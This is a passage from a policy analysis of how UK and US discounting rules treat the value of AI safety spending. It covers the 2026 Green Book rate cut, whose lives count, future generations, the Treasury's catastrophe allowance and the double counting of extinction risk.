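The tests have some merit, because a minister who sees only one figure cannot tell that the case for a project depends on the choice of discount rate. The inputs that Freeman and Groom consider plausible, including the disaster term, give riskless rates from 0% to about 3.1%. A benefit of £100 in 75 years keeps its full value at the lower rate and is worth £10 at the higher one. But a department that may present several rates can draw attention to whichever one suits it.

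The choice of discount rate matters much less for a catastrophe that might happen within ten years. At the same two rates, £100 in ten years is worth £100 or £74 today. Estimates of how much a programme reduces the risk can easily differ by a factor of ten, so officials with limited time would do better to test those estimates than the discount rate.

### What the government decided

The Treasury announced the cut to 3% on 4 September 2026. It said the lower rate would give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing" (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). On 22 October, ministers linked the cut to a wider effort to steer investment towards neglected places (HM Treasury, *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up*, 2026). The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the new rate in the Budget on 28 October,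 and the Treasury issued a revised Green Book the same day.

Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), which does not name the three they did not accept. Ministers also agreed to review the discount rate every five years. The university mentions other amendments to the rate but does not describe them.

The September and October announcements give only the headline rate, and the rates after year 30 make a considerable difference. The old schedule already fell to 3% in year 31. If the Treasury changed only the headline rate, the UK now has a flat 3% for the first 75 years. If it adopted the full schedule that Freeman and Groom proposed, distant benefits gain much more:

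| £100 arriving in | Old schedule | 3% headline, old later rates | Freeman and Groom's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | £71 | £74 | £74 |
| 30 years | £36 | £41 | £41 |
| 50 years | £20 | £23 | £25 |
| 75 years | £9 | £11 | £14 |
| 100 years | £5.10 | £5.90 | £7.80 |
| 125 years | £2.70 | £3.20 | £4.50 |

In the middle column, every benefit more than 30 years away is worth 16% more than under the old schedule. In the last column, the increase grows with time and reaches 53% for benefits a century away. The Treasury published a 19-page response to the review on Budget day. Officials appraising benefits beyond year 30 should take the later rates from that response and the revised guidance, not from the press releases.

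The cut changes which projects look best but does not add money to any budget. Suppose two projects cost the same. The first brings £100 million in ten years, and the second brings £160 million in twenty-five. At 3.5%, the first is worth £71 million today and the second £68 million. At 3%, the first is worth £74 million and the second £76 million, so the second now ranks higher.

The new rate adds little to the estimated value of AI safety spending if the danger is close. The hypothetical programme described earlier would save 100 lives on average in a disaster ten years away. Its benefit is worth about £160 million at the old rate and £168 million at the new one. Lowering the estimated cut in risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,500 would cancel the whole gain.

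### Less weight on the benefit-cost ratio

The Treasury had already made another change, concerning benefit-cost ratios, that may matter more for AI safety. Its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists a "continued over-emphasis" on these ratios among the problems that the 2025 review identified. Officials and ministers were treating the ratio as a pass mark, although it leaves out many benefits because nobody can put a monetary value on them.

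The February 2026 edition of the Green Book defines value for money as a balanced judgement about the best use of public resources to meet an objective. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* lists what decision makers should consider: costs and benefits with a monetary value, effects without one, risk and uncertainty, and who gains and loses. The benefit-cost ratio is still part of the evidence, but no single figure decides value for money.

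This helps programmes whose main benefit is hard to price. Suppose a £100 million programme of AI security research brings £40 million of benefits that officials can value, such as fewer cyber attacks on companies. Its benefit-cost ratio is 0.4, which looks poor. A minister may still approve it after judging that the lower risk of catastrophe is worth at least the missing £60 million. If the catastrophe would kill one million people in ten years' time, the programme would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 28,000 to be worth that much.

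A balanced judgement is open to bias because almost any project has some unpriced benefit, and the people who describe that benefit usually want the project to go ahead. A department can guard against this by publishing the threshold, as in the example, so that others can debate whether the programme is likely to reach it.

The Treasury's reviewers, Freeman and Groom, want officials to include more effects, such as health, in the priced total and to discount all of it in the same way. The Treasury, however, has told decision makers to rely less on that total. If DSIT chooses not to price the catastrophes that the AI Security Institute might prevent, the discount rate will apply to little more than the institute's costs. Four yearly payments of £60 million are worth about £220 million today at 3.5% and £223 million at 3%.

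## Deciding whose benefits count and how far ahead

Before discounting anything, an appraiser has to decide whose lives to count. The US and UK governments both include their own people in the main total and leave out most foreigners, though they differ on exactly whom to include. Neither limits the count to people already alive.

### Citizens, residents and foreigners

In the 1992 version of A-94, OMB tells agencies to base net present value on benefits and costs to US citizens, and to report effects outside the United States separately. Read literally, these categories leave out an injury to a noncitizen living in Texas, and both include the death of a US citizen living in Paris.

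The 2003 version of Circular A-4 covers "citizens and residents", so an engineer who lives in the United States but isn't a citizen counts when an agency analyses a regulation. It was unclear whether an American living in Paris counted, because OMB contrasted citizens and residents with effects beyond the country's borders. In its press release *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (2023), OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, gave this confusion as a reason for rewriting the passage. OMB's *Circular No. A-94* (2023) directed agencies to focus on citizens and residents, including citizens living abroad, "in many circumstances" and to include foreigners abroad in others.

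British officials estimate effects on UK residents. On that wording a French nurse in Leeds counts and a British pensioner in Spain does not.

| Rulebook | People in the main total | Foreigners living abroad |
|---|---|---|
| A-94 (1992), in force | US citizens | Reported separately |
| A-4 (2003), in force | US citizens and residents | Outside the main total |
| A-94 and A-4 (2023), revoked | US citizens and residents, wherever they live | In the main total in some circumstances |
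| Green Book | UK residents | Outside the main total |

Whether a benefit counts depends on who receives it, regardless of where the danger begins. If British-funded research stops an AI-designed pathogen from escaping in another country, the lives it saves in the UK count in full. So do the losses British firms avoid if such research prevents a disaster abroad that would have cut off their supply of computer chips.

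### How much the boundary changes

Suppose an AI disaster ten years from now would kill 1% of people everywhere, about 82 million in all, including 3.4 million Americans. A US programme costing $500 million would cut its probability by 1 in 100,000, which on average saves 820 lives worldwide, 34 of them American. At $14.2 million each, the American lives are worth about $245 million today with a 7% discount rate and $396 million with a 2% rate. Both are less than the programme's cost, so it fails if the agency counts only Americans. If the agency valued everyone's life equally, the benefit at 7% would be about $5.9 billion, nearly twelve times the cost.

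The last figure probably overstates what people would pay for safety, because people in poorer countries can pay less. If the agency valued each foreign life at a quarter of the American figure, the benefit would be about $1.7 billion, still more than three times the cost. Many people would object to that adjustment, since US agencies do not assign lower values to the lives of poorer Americans.

Whether a government counts benefits to people abroad matters even more for a small country. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and the UK less than 1%. If every government counts only benefits to its own people, each may reject a programme that would be well worth the money for all of them together.

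### Why OMB let agencies count foreigners in 2023

The April 2023 draft of A-4 listed four situations in which an agency might include effects on foreigners living abroad in its main analysis. *Planned updates to U.S. regulatory analysis methods*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the list. These effects could stand in for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate, or for national interests such as security and diplomacy. Counting them might also persuade other countries to act against a shared problem, or the law might require or support a global calculation.

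Most of these reasons appeal to American interests. LawAI (2023), a research institute that studies law and AI, welcomed the change for similar reasons. It argued that pandemics and climate change require countries to cooperate on regulation, and that the United States benefits when they do.

An agency can use part of this argument even under the 1992 rules, because protection that Americans receive from other governments' efforts is a benefit to Americans. Suppose the US programme in the example above might lead other governments to start programmes that would give Americans a further $300 million of protection. If they were certain to do so, the benefit to Americans would be $545 million and the US programme would pass. If the chance were one in two, the expected benefit would be $395 million and it would fail.

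Blomquist objected mainly because of this uncertainty. In his peer review, *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, he accepted that Americans might pay something to make an international agreement more likely, but warned that its value would depend on uncertain negotiations and compliance. He wanted the main analysis to cover only citizens and residents within US borders. Viscusi recommended only that agencies report domestic benefits whenever they report global ones. OMB's final text largely followed Viscusi's recommendation. According to Febrizio and colleagues, an agency that carried out a global analysis was to add a separate one for US citizens and residents, unless it could not separate the effects accurately in practice.

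OIRA also pointed out that the older practice was inconsistent. Many companies that bear the cost of US regulations have foreign shareholders, and agencies had always counted those shareholders' losses. If an AI licensing rule costs developers $100 million and foreigners own 30% of their shares, the cost to Americans is $70 million. An agency that uses the full $100 million but leaves out every foreign life saved biases the result against the rule. It could correct this by removing the foreign costs or adding the foreign benefits.

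With the 2023 texts revoked, the practical option for US agencies is to present two totals, a main one for Americans and a separate one for effects abroad. The 1992 wording does not stop an agency from putting a dollar value on those effects. A British department could also present two totals, as long as it kept the UK total distinct.

### People who are not yet born

A "citizen-only" appraisal could count only today's citizens, or it could also count people who will be citizens when the benefit arrives. The rulebooks point to the second meaning. The 1992 text calls for comprehensive estimates of benefits to society, sets no end date and does not require beneficiaries to be alive already. OMB's 2003 rules for regulations allow an extra test at a lower discount rate when a rule has important effects on future generations, which would make no sense if those generations did not count. The old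 Green Book guidance on transfers of wealth between generations implies the same.

In 2023 OMB was more explicit, requiring agencies to choose a period long enough to capture all the important effects. Febrizio and colleagues note that agencies could not stop earlier if the omitted effects might influence the decision. A footnote in the April draft applied this to catastrophes, allowing an agency assessing a rule that might prevent one to consider the long-run effects on future generations as well as the effects on the people hit first. According to Sunstein's *The Economic Constitution of the United States* (2024), the final version gave new directions on effects on future generations. These lapsed with the rest of the 2023 text.

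In a stable population where everyone lives to 80, one-eighth of the people alive ten years from now will have been born after today. The share will be three-eighths in thirty years, and in eighty years it will be everyone. Under this simple model, about four of the 34 American lives in the earlier example would belong to children who do not exist yet. Leaving them out would cut the benefit by about 12%, which is small next to the effect of leaving out foreigners. For a disaster thirty years away, leaving out people not yet born would cut the benefit by more than a third.

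An appraisal can count future citizens and still give them little weight. At a 7% discount rate, a benefit of $100 in eighty years is worth 45 cents today, so an American agency can include people living then and barely change its total. UK officials give future citizens more weight but stop counting benefits after 125 years.

Some common arguments for leaving out foreigners would also exclude future citizens. Foreigners living abroad do not vote in US elections and mostly do not pay US taxes, but neither do Americans who will be born in 2060. OMB wrote in the draft that because future citizens and residents cannot take part in today's decisions, society must give some consideration to their interests. A government that accepts this reasoning and still excludes foreigners needs a different justification, such as a special duty to its own political community.

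A catastrophe could also prevent people from being born. The value of a statistical life does not cover these people, because it measures what existing people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If a disaster killed everyone in a country, an appraiser using the standard method would count the deaths but omit all the later generations. Whether their absence is a loss, and how large a loss, is a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about decisions that affect who will exist.

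### The value of a life saved later

Once the appraiser has decided whose lives count, they need to give each life saved a value for the year in which the programme saves it. That value will probably rise with incomes. Economists measure this response with the income elasticity, η (eta). A 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 1% if η is 1, and by 0.5% if η is 0.5.

With income growing at g a year, the value of a life rises by about ηg a year. The present value of a life saved in year t is then:

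Value today × ((1 + ηg) ÷ (1 + r))^t

For small percentages, this is nearly the same as keeping the value constant and discounting at r − ηg.

HSE's figure of £2.264 million can serve as the starting value. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year and η is 1, a life saved in thirty years will have a value of about £3.54 million in that year. Discounted at 3%, that is £1.46 million today, or 64% of the starting value. Without growth in the value, the same life would be worth £0.93 million, or 41%. The next table gives the share of a life's starting value that remains after discounting at constant rates:

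| Life saved in | 3%, constant value | 3%, value grows 1.5% a year | 7%, constant value | 7%, value grows 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 74% | 86% | 51% | 59% |
| 30 years | 41% | 64% | 13% | 21% |
| 100 years | 5% | 23% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The value of future lives saved depends on η, the income elasticity of the value placed on a life. At a 3% discount rate, a life saved in year 30 is worth 52% as much as one saved at the start if η is 0.5, and 72% as much if η is 1.25. The US Department of Transportation raises the value it places on a life in line with real incomes, which is equivalent to an η of 1.

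OMB's 1992 rules allow US agencies to include growth in the value of safety when they estimate future benefits. Analyses in constant dollars may include expected changes in relative prices if there is a reasonable basis for estimating them, and the value of safety rising faster than other prices is one such change. An agency would have to explain its estimate, but it wouldn't need an exemption from the 7% rate.

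### The logic of the old health rate

The UK's former 1.5% discount rate for health gave almost the same result for a different reason. If good health benefits people just as much when they are richer, but each extra pound benefits them less, the value of health in pounds must rise by μg a year.

The Treasury's old assumptions implied that the value of health benefits grew by 2% a year, and subtracting that from the old 3.5% headline rate gives 1.5%. An official could discount a £100 health benefit in year 30 at 1.5% and get £64. Increasing the £100 by 2% a year to £181 and then discounting at 3.5% gives £65. The results differ slightly because subtracting one rate from the other is an approximation.

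Officials must not combine the two methods by raising the value of health by 2% a year and also discounting it at 1.5%. A health benefit worth £100 if received now would then be valued at £116 if received in thirty years, and at even more after a longer wait.

Freeman and Groom would keep only the rising money values. If the value of health grows by their possible default of 2% a year, £100 of health in thirty years is worth about £75 at a 3% discount rate. That default is close to the 1.875% a year implied by their assumptions of 1.5% income growth and a μ of 1.25.

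The proposal would state the assumed growth in the value of health separately, whereas the old health rate included it in a single number. A critic could then ask why the Treasury expects the value of health to rise by 2% when it expects incomes to rise by 1.5%. It would be important to have one central estimate, because a department that could pick its own growth rate for the value of lives could offset much of the discount rate.

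Future lives do not matter more just because their money value is higher. If η equals μ, the two growth terms cancel, so rising incomes neither raise nor lower the weight of a future life. What remains of the discount rate is impatience plus whatever adjustments the Treasury makes for risk.

### Discounting for time alone

Many philosophers reject the impatience part of the discount rate. Ramsey, after whom the rule is named, wrote in 1928 that giving later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones was ethically indefensible. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The delay does not reduce the child's pain or the responsibility of the person who left the glass.

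OMB cited both works in the 2023 draft, in a passage that *Planned updates to U.S. regulatory analysis methods* quotes at length. OMB accepted that most people are impatient in their own spending but doubted that society should be impatient when it chooses between generations. A person who spends money at 30 instead of saving it for age 70 will have less herself, but when a government discounts deaths in 2120, the consequences fall on other people.

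Parfit accepted that there are often good reasons to give less weight to a distant benefit, because it may never arrive or its recipients may be richer. But these reasons do not grow steadily stronger with time, so he wanted people to state them directly instead of using time as a proxy. The Ramsey rule partly does this by including a separate term for growth. OMB likewise noted in the draft that a government that weighs every generation's wellbeing equally may still discount future consumption if it expects people to be richer, or if a catastrophe might prevent the benefit from arriving.

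Defenders of a positive δ reply that a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences, including their impatience. They also fear that giving future people equal weight would demand too much of the present, because there may be so many of them that almost any sacrifice today would look worthwhile. Parfit answered this second point by proposing a limit on how much any generation must give up, which would deal with the problem directly without implying that later suffering matters less. The democratic argument seems stronger for projects that mainly affect today's voters than for projects that mainly affect people after those voters have died.

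This dispute matters much less for lives saved within a few decades than its strong language suggests. The Treasury's δ of 0.5% reduces the value of a life saved in thirty years by 14%. Removing it would lower the 3% headline rate to 2.5%, and the life in the earlier example would keep 75% of its starting value instead of 64%. The effect becomes extreme over very long periods. At 0.5% a year, one death today counts as much as 147 deaths a thousand years from now.

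In the US, the argument is even weaker against the official discount rate for spending. The 7% rate in A-94 is based on private returns, so a reader who rejects impatience altogether would still have to answer the argument that government spending displaces private investment.

Another practical objection to discounting costs but not lives is that it could favour postponing a programme forever. Suppose a £100 million programme would save 50 lives whenever the government ran it. If officials discounted only the cost, at 3% a year, waiting ten years would reduce its present value to £74 million and leave the 50 lives unchanged. Waiting another ten years would look better still, as would every later delay. This objection is weaker for AI safety, where a programme that starts after the disaster saves nobody, but it applies to many ordinary health and safety projects.

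### Showing fairness separately

The Treasury asked Freeman and Groom whether its guidance on transfers of wealth between generations was still appropriate. They advised leaving fairness out of the discount rate and letting ministers judge it from undiscounted yearly figures.

However, this approach gives ministers no guidance on how much weight to give the yearly figures. A minister who sees a poor discounted total beside a large number of lives saved in 2090 may go by the total alone, particularly if the money has to come from this year's budget.

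It also matters whether the figures are in pounds or in deaths prevented. With growth of 1.5% a year, a life that HSE values at £2.264 million today would be valued at about £5.5 million in sixty years. A table of undiscounted pounds would make one death then look more than twice as bad as one death now. A count of expected deaths prevented in each year avoids that problem. It would also let ministers see whether the case for a programme such as the AI Security Institute depends on the next ten years or the next hundred.

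The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to discount all future benefits, even those without a dollar value. At a 7% rate, an agency would count 100 deaths prevented in thirty years as about 13. But OMB also tells agencies in the same document to report key results, such as yearly benefits and costs, so that others can check the analysis. An agency can therefore publish the undiscounted 100 alongside the discounted 13 without breaking any rule.

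## The catastrophic-risk component and the danger of counting a risk twice

Until October 2026, one of the 3.5 percentage points in the UK discount rate was an allowance for catastrophes, which the Treasury called L. An official appraising an AI safety programme also has to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because the programme's benefit depends on it. If L already covers that catastrophe, the official may count the same risk twice. This is hard to check, because the Treasury rewrote its description of L twice and never said how much of the 1 point each risk accounted for.

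### What the Treasury said L covered

In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom trace how the Treasury's description of L has changed. In 2003 the Treasury described L as the likelihood of an event so devastating that it would wipe out or radically alter the returns from all policies and projects. Its examples were natural disasters, major wars and new technology that makes a project obsolete early. These risks are very different, since a major war could ruin a whole country, while a new technology might make one project worthless and leave everyone else richer.

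After Freeman, Groom and Michael Spackman reviewed the discount rate in 2018, the Treasury kept L at 1% but redefined it as an allowance for unpredictable risks that officials do not normally include in an appraisal. The examples were now rapid technological advances and natural disasters "not directly connected to the appraisal". The Treasury also said L included a small premium for systematic risk, because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with national income. The reviewers had raised the possibility of rare economic disasters, which would lower the discount rate, but the Treasury made no deduction for them.

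In February 2026 HM Treasury dropped the technology example and kept the other two parts. It also called the 1% a "probability", which cannot be quite right if the figure includes a premium for systematic risk. It told officials working on foreign aid, in the same guidance, that the probability of catastrophic risk can differ significantly between countries. The chance of human extinction is the same for every country, so L must have covered more than extinction.

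The uncertainty also affected the estimates of impatience. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) notes that an earlier survey of experts had not asked about impatience and L separately, so some experts may have meant their answers to cover both. The report suggests that the answers may even have been consistent with no impatience at all.

### Where the 1% came from

The Treasury cited four papers for the figure in 2003. According to Freeman and Groom, three of them estimated the risk that an individual dies. In one of these, Erhun Kula argued that people discount the future by the chance that they will not live to see it, and used the average death rate, 1.18% in 1975. Only the fourth paper, by the economist David Newbery, concerned the end of humanity.

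The death rate is the wrong measure for a government, because other people will be alive to receive the benefits. Freeman and Groom imagine two equally well-off societies with stable populations. Everyone dies at 65 in the first and at 70 in the second. About 1.5% of people die each year in the first and 1.4% in the second, so an official using the death rate would discount future benefits more heavily in the first, even though the same number of people would enjoy the same benefits in both societies in every future year.

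Freeman and Groom conclude that L combined extinction, individual mortality and obsolescence "each in unspecified quantities", alongside the premium for systematic risk. An official who wanted to take AI catastrophe out of L therefore had no figure to subtract.

### L as a yearly probability

If L were purely a hazard rate, meaning the yearly probability of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, it would imply a very dangerous world. With a constant hazard of h a year, the chance of surviving for t years is:

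Chance of survival = e^(−ht)

If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is e^(−1), or about 37%, and the chance of extinction is about 63%. The same formula turns an estimate for a century into a yearly rate. If the chance of surviving 100 years is S, the yearly rate is h = −ln(S) ÷ 100.

| Estimate | Yearly hazard | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 100 years |
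|---|---|---|---|
| L read as a hazard rate | 1% | 26% | 63% |
| Even odds of surviving the century | 0.7% | 19% | 50% |
| Toby Ord | 0.18% | 5% | 17% |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 3% | 10% |

Freeman and Groom attribute the even odds to the astronomer Martin Rees. But in the sentence they quote from his 2003 book, Rees gives those odds for civilisation surviving the century "without a serious setback". A setback is much less than extinction, so 0.7% a year is too high an extinction risk to infer from what Rees wrote.

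The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, counting a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. He put the chance from AI at one in ten, which is about 0.105% a year. By his estimate, the risk from AI alone is about as large as the Stern Review's figure for all extinction risks together.

None of these figures is a measurement, and one economist who answered Freeman and Groom's survey said Stern's number seemed "sort of pulled out of thin air". Even so, a government that believed the yearly chance of extinction was 1% would surely spend far more on preventing it than the UK does.

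In 2008 the Treasury introduced the extra test for very long projects, which follows the Stern Review in setting impatience to zero but kept L at 1%, ten times Stern's allowance for extinction. With the Treasury's growth term of 2%, Stern's allowance would have given a discount rate of 2.1%, but the test started at 3%. At constant rates, £100 in fifty years is worth £35 today at 2.1% and £23 at 3%.

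In an appraisal that counts only UK residents, the relevant risk is that British society ends. This risk must be at least as high as the risk of human extinction, because some disasters could destroy the UK and spare other countries. That is a reason to choose a figure somewhat above Stern's, though hardly as high as 1%.

### What survival is worth

The hazard rate has a large effect on the value of preventing extinction, because it determines how long a future the programme is likely to save. Suppose a society enjoys the same amount of welfare, u, every year for as long as it exists. An official reduces the welfare of each later year for impatience, δ, and for the chance that society will no longer exist, h. The weight on year t is e^(−δt) × e^(−ht), and adding up all future years gives:

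Value of the future = u ÷ (δ + h)

There is no growth term because u is welfare, not money, and a unit of welfare is worth the same to rich and poor.

Now add a one-off extinction risk of ε, such as the release of a single dangerous AI system. With the risk, the expected value of the future is (1 − ε) × u ÷ (δ + h). A programme that removes the risk therefore gains:

Gain = εu ÷ (δ + h)

With δ at 0.5% and h at 1%, δ + h is 1.5%, so the future is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years of current welfare. If h is 0.1%, it is worth about 167 years. Removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction is then worth about two and a half days of society's welfare with the higher h and six days with the lower. Lowering h from 1% to 0.1% therefore reduces the break-even risk reduction by 60%.

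| Hazard rate (h) | Years of welfare, δ = 0.5% | Same, stopping after 125 years | Years of welfare, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67 | 56 | 100 |
| 0.18% | 147 | 84 | 549 |
| 0.1% | 167 | 88 | 1,000 |

The choice of hazard matters less under the Treasury's 125-year limit, where the lowest hazard makes the future worth about 1.6 times as much as the highest, compared with 2.5 times without the limit. The choice matters most to someone who rejects impatience altogether, because the hazard h alone then limits the value of the future.

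The formula depends on strong assumptions. If annual welfare grows, the future is worth more and the choice of h matters more. With welfare growing by 0.5% a year, the future is worth 100 years of current welfare at a hazard of 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. The formula also counts everyone who would be born after the disaster was avoided. A standard appraisal based on the value of a statistical life leaves those people out, so its result does not depend on h in this way.

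### Putting the AI risk in both places

Suppose an ordinary project, such as a hospital, will bring £100 of benefits in thirty years if no catastrophe happens first. With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of that is 74%. An official can reduce the expected benefit to £74, or leave it at £100 and add 1 percentage point to the discount rate, with almost the same result. If the official does both, the risk is counted twice and the benefit falls to £55 before any other discounting.

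The benefit estimate for AI safety spending already compares the risk of an AI catastrophe with and without the programme. If the discount rate also includes that risk, the official marks down the lives saved for the chance that an AI catastrophe has already killed those people, even though the programme is meant to lower that chance.

Ord's figures give a total hazard of about 0.182% a year, or 0.077% without AI if the risks are independent. If a programme permanently ended the danger from AI, only the other hazards would remain, and at an impatience of 0.5% the future would be worth about 173 years of welfare. An official who left AI in the hazard rate would get 147 years, which is 15% too low. An official who used L at 1% would get 67 years, which is more than 60% too low. On these figures, setting L at 1% causes a much larger error than leaving AI in the hazard rate.

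Some AI risk can belong in the hazard rate, h. A programme might make one AI system safe but do nothing about more powerful systems built later. The people it saves would still face the danger from those later systems, so that danger belongs in h. The official should leave out only the risk that the programme removes.

The Treasury's phrase "not directly connected to the appraisal" supports this distinction. An AI catastrophe is directly connected to an appraisal of AI safety spending, so L should not have included it in that case. But the Treasury set L at 1% for nearly every project and did not explain how to adjust it.

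The error was small for a disaster in the near future. The programme described earlier, which would save 100 lives on average in a disaster ten years away, had a benefit of about £160 million at a discount rate of 3.5%. Without L, the rate would have been 2.5% and the benefit £177 million. For a disaster thirty years away, removing L would have raised the benefit by about a third, from £81 million to £108 million.

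US officials do not face the problem in this form, because their 7% rate has no separate catastrophe component to remove.

### Treating the hazard as fixed

Building a hazard into the discount rate assumes that nobody can change the hazard. That may be reasonable when appraising a railway, but an AI safety programme is meant to lower the hazard. If an official values the future with and without the programme using the same hazard rate h, the result leaves out the longer expected future. On Ord's figures, ending the AI risk permanently would raise the value of the future from 147 to 173 years of welfare, but an official who kept h fixed would record no gain.

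A programme may also lower the hazard a little in every future year. If it permanently cuts h by a small amount Δ, the gain is approximately:

Gain = uΔ ÷ (δ + h)²

The square makes the starting hazard more important. Lowering h from 1% to 0.1% makes removing a one-off risk 2.5 times as valuable and a small permanent cut in risk about six times as valuable. A society that faces many dangers gains little from permanently reducing one of them, because it may not last long enough to benefit.

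The hazard from AI is also unlikely to stay constant. Freeman and Groom say that officials should model a risk directly if its probability changes over time, depends on policy or varies with the state of the economy. AI risk meets at least the first two conditions. Suppose all of it falls within the next twenty years, after which people either have safe systems or have suffered the catastrophe. Those who avoid the catastrophe would then face only the other hazards, and their future would be worth 173 years of welfare, compared with 147 under a constant hazard that included AI.

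### Ignoring other catastrophes

An official who removes L to avoid double counting can wrongly leave out other risks. People who survive the arrival of advanced AI could still die in a pandemic or a nuclear war. If the official sets h to zero, the future is worth 200 years of welfare at an impatience rate of 0.5%, compared with 173 when Ord's other hazards are included. That overstates the gain by about 15%. If the official also sets impatience to zero, the future has no finite value, and any reduction in extinction risk would justify any cost.

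An appraisal that ignores other dangers overstates the benefit of removing one, and the error grows with the size of those other dangers. Suppose AI and pandemics each have an independent 50% chance of ending society this century. The chance of surviving both is 25%. A programme that removes the AI risk raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. An official who ignored pandemics would put the gain at 50 points.

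Appraising each danger separately can also understate the value of dealing with both. In this example, removing either risk alone gains 25 points, so adding two separate appraisals gives 50. Removing both raises the chance of survival from 25% to 100%, a gain of 75 points. Freeman and Groom cite a 2015 paper by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, which shows that officials cannot always evaluate catastrophes one at a time. This is an argument for the UK government to appraise AI safety together with the defences against biological threats that it announced in the same package.

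### Why survivable disasters lower the rate

So far "catastrophe" has meant the end of society, a risk that raises the discount rate. Most disasters that officials consider would leave many people alive but poorer, and the risk of these lowers the rate.

Suppose the government can set aside £1 for next year. If there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to use it, its expected value falls by 1%, so the discount rate should be about 1 percentage point higher.

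Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that everyone's consumption will halve. An extra pound would then help people more, because they would have less. If μ is 1.25, it would do about 2.4 times as much good as now. The average value of an extra pound is (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 2.4), or about 1.014. The discount rate should therefore be about 1.4 percentage points lower.

An AI catastrophe could be survivable or unsurvivable. A cyber attack that shut down banks and power stations might halve consumption, while the worst scenarios end in extinction. An official who wanted to allow for "AI risk" in the discount rate would have to separate the survivable disasters from the unsurvivable ones to know whether to raise or lower the rate. It is simpler to estimate both kinds directly when calculating the programme's benefits.

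How long a survivable disaster lasts also matters. If consumption recovers within a year, as it largely did after the Covid collapse of 2020, only the benefits that arrive during that year become more valuable. If consumption never recovers, benefits in every later year become more valuable too.

### How large the rare-disaster term should be

Freeman and Groom support their deduction of 0.5 points by comparing two sets of evidence in their annexes. The first is UK data for 1831 to 2025, in which consumption per person fell by more than 5% in only five years: 1916, 1917, 1921, 1940 and 2020. The second is a harsher global estimate, based on work by the economist Robert Barro, of a 1.7% chance each year of a 29% fall in consumption.

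Freeman and Groom calculate that the UK record would lower the riskless rate by 0.74 to 0.77 percentage points and that the global estimate would lower it by 1.63. These figures are too high because the calculation counts part of the effect twice.

The global estimate puts the chance of a 29% fall in consumption at 1.7%. If μ is 1.25, an extra pound does 1.53 times as much good after such a fall. The risk raises the average value of next year's pound by about 0.9%, so the riskless rate should fall by 0.9 points. That reduction already accounts for disasters making people poorer on average, but Freeman and Groom subtract a further 0.73 points for the same average loss. Elsewhere in the annexes, they correctly count the loss only once when they work through a 2% chance of an economic collapse within ten years. Applying the same method to the UK record would lower the riskless rate by about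 0.4 points.

Freeman and Groom's recommended 0.5 points lies between the corrected figures of 0.4 and 0.9, so it may still be reasonable, but this depends on what the growth forecast means. If 1.5% is the growth expected in years without a disaster, the corrected figures apply. If it is an average that includes disaster years, the growth term already includes the average loss. The catastrophe component should then cover only the extra caution about very bad outcomes, which is worth less than 0.1 points on the UK record and about 0.2 on the global estimate. Freeman and Groom chose 1.5% partly because it is in line with growth over the past fifty years, which include 2020, so the lower figures may apply.

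The historical record may also understate the danger, because it contains only disasters that have happened, and none of them was an AI catastrophe. Economists call this a "peso problem". It could justify a larger deduction, but nobody can estimate the size from the UK data. It also means that an official who adds the AI risk to a programme's benefits is not repeating something already in those data.

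### L after the 2026 review

Freeman and Groom kept L at 1%, but only as their premium for systematic risk. Their reviewed evidence for that premium comes from financial markets, surveys and other countries, with no estimate of the chance of extinction. They assigned the other parts of the old L as follows:

| Risk in the old L | Where Freeman and Groom put it |
|---|---|
| Survivable economic disasters | A deduction of 0.5 points from the riskless rate |
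| A project becoming obsolete | The estimate of the project's benefits |
| Individual deaths | The benefits, if the project changes the risk of death |
| The end of society | Outside the rate, with a separate adjustment possible in principle |

Moving obsolescence into the benefits could matter a great deal for AI safety research. If there is a 20% chance each year that new AI systems make a set of safety tests useless, the chance that the tests still work after five years is only 33%. An allowance of 1% a year would put it at 95%. This change would lower the estimated value of some AI safety programmes, whereas removing extinction from the rate would raise it.

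The separate adjustment for extinction would usually be small. An official could multiply the benefits in each year by the chance that no unrelated catastrophe has ended society by then. With Ord's figure for risks other than AI, 0.077% a year, this would reduce benefits thirty years from now by about 2% and benefits 125 years from now by about 9%. Freeman and Groom consider any such figure deeply uncertain, so an official who uses one should show it separately from the discount rate.

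Officials cannot tell from the new headline rate whether the Treasury adopted the new meaning of L, because it could also have reached 3% by keeping the old formula and cutting only its growth forecast to 1.5% (0.5% + (1 × 1.5%) + 1% = 3%). They can find the Treasury's position in its formal response, on HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* page (2026). If the old meaning still applies, an official appraising AI safety spending has to make a case for taking AI catastrophe out of L. If the new meaning applies, L contains no catastrophe probability, but the official has to ask whether a premium for systematic risk suits a programme whose benefits come in a disaster.

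## Adjusting for risk: does AI safety spending count as insurance?

Freeman and Groom's 3% rate for the UK includes 1 percentage point for the risk of projects that do best in good times. They proposed only 1.5% for some programmes that protect people in bad times. Whether AI safety spending should get that lower rate depends on what the money buys. A backup payment system is most useful during a disaster, but if research prevents the disaster, people enjoy the benefits in ordinary times.

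### A pound in a bad year

Suppose next year is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good year everyone consumes 20% more than now, and in a bad year 20% less. One project pays £100 only if the year is good, and another pays £100 only if it is bad. Each has an expected benefit of £50.

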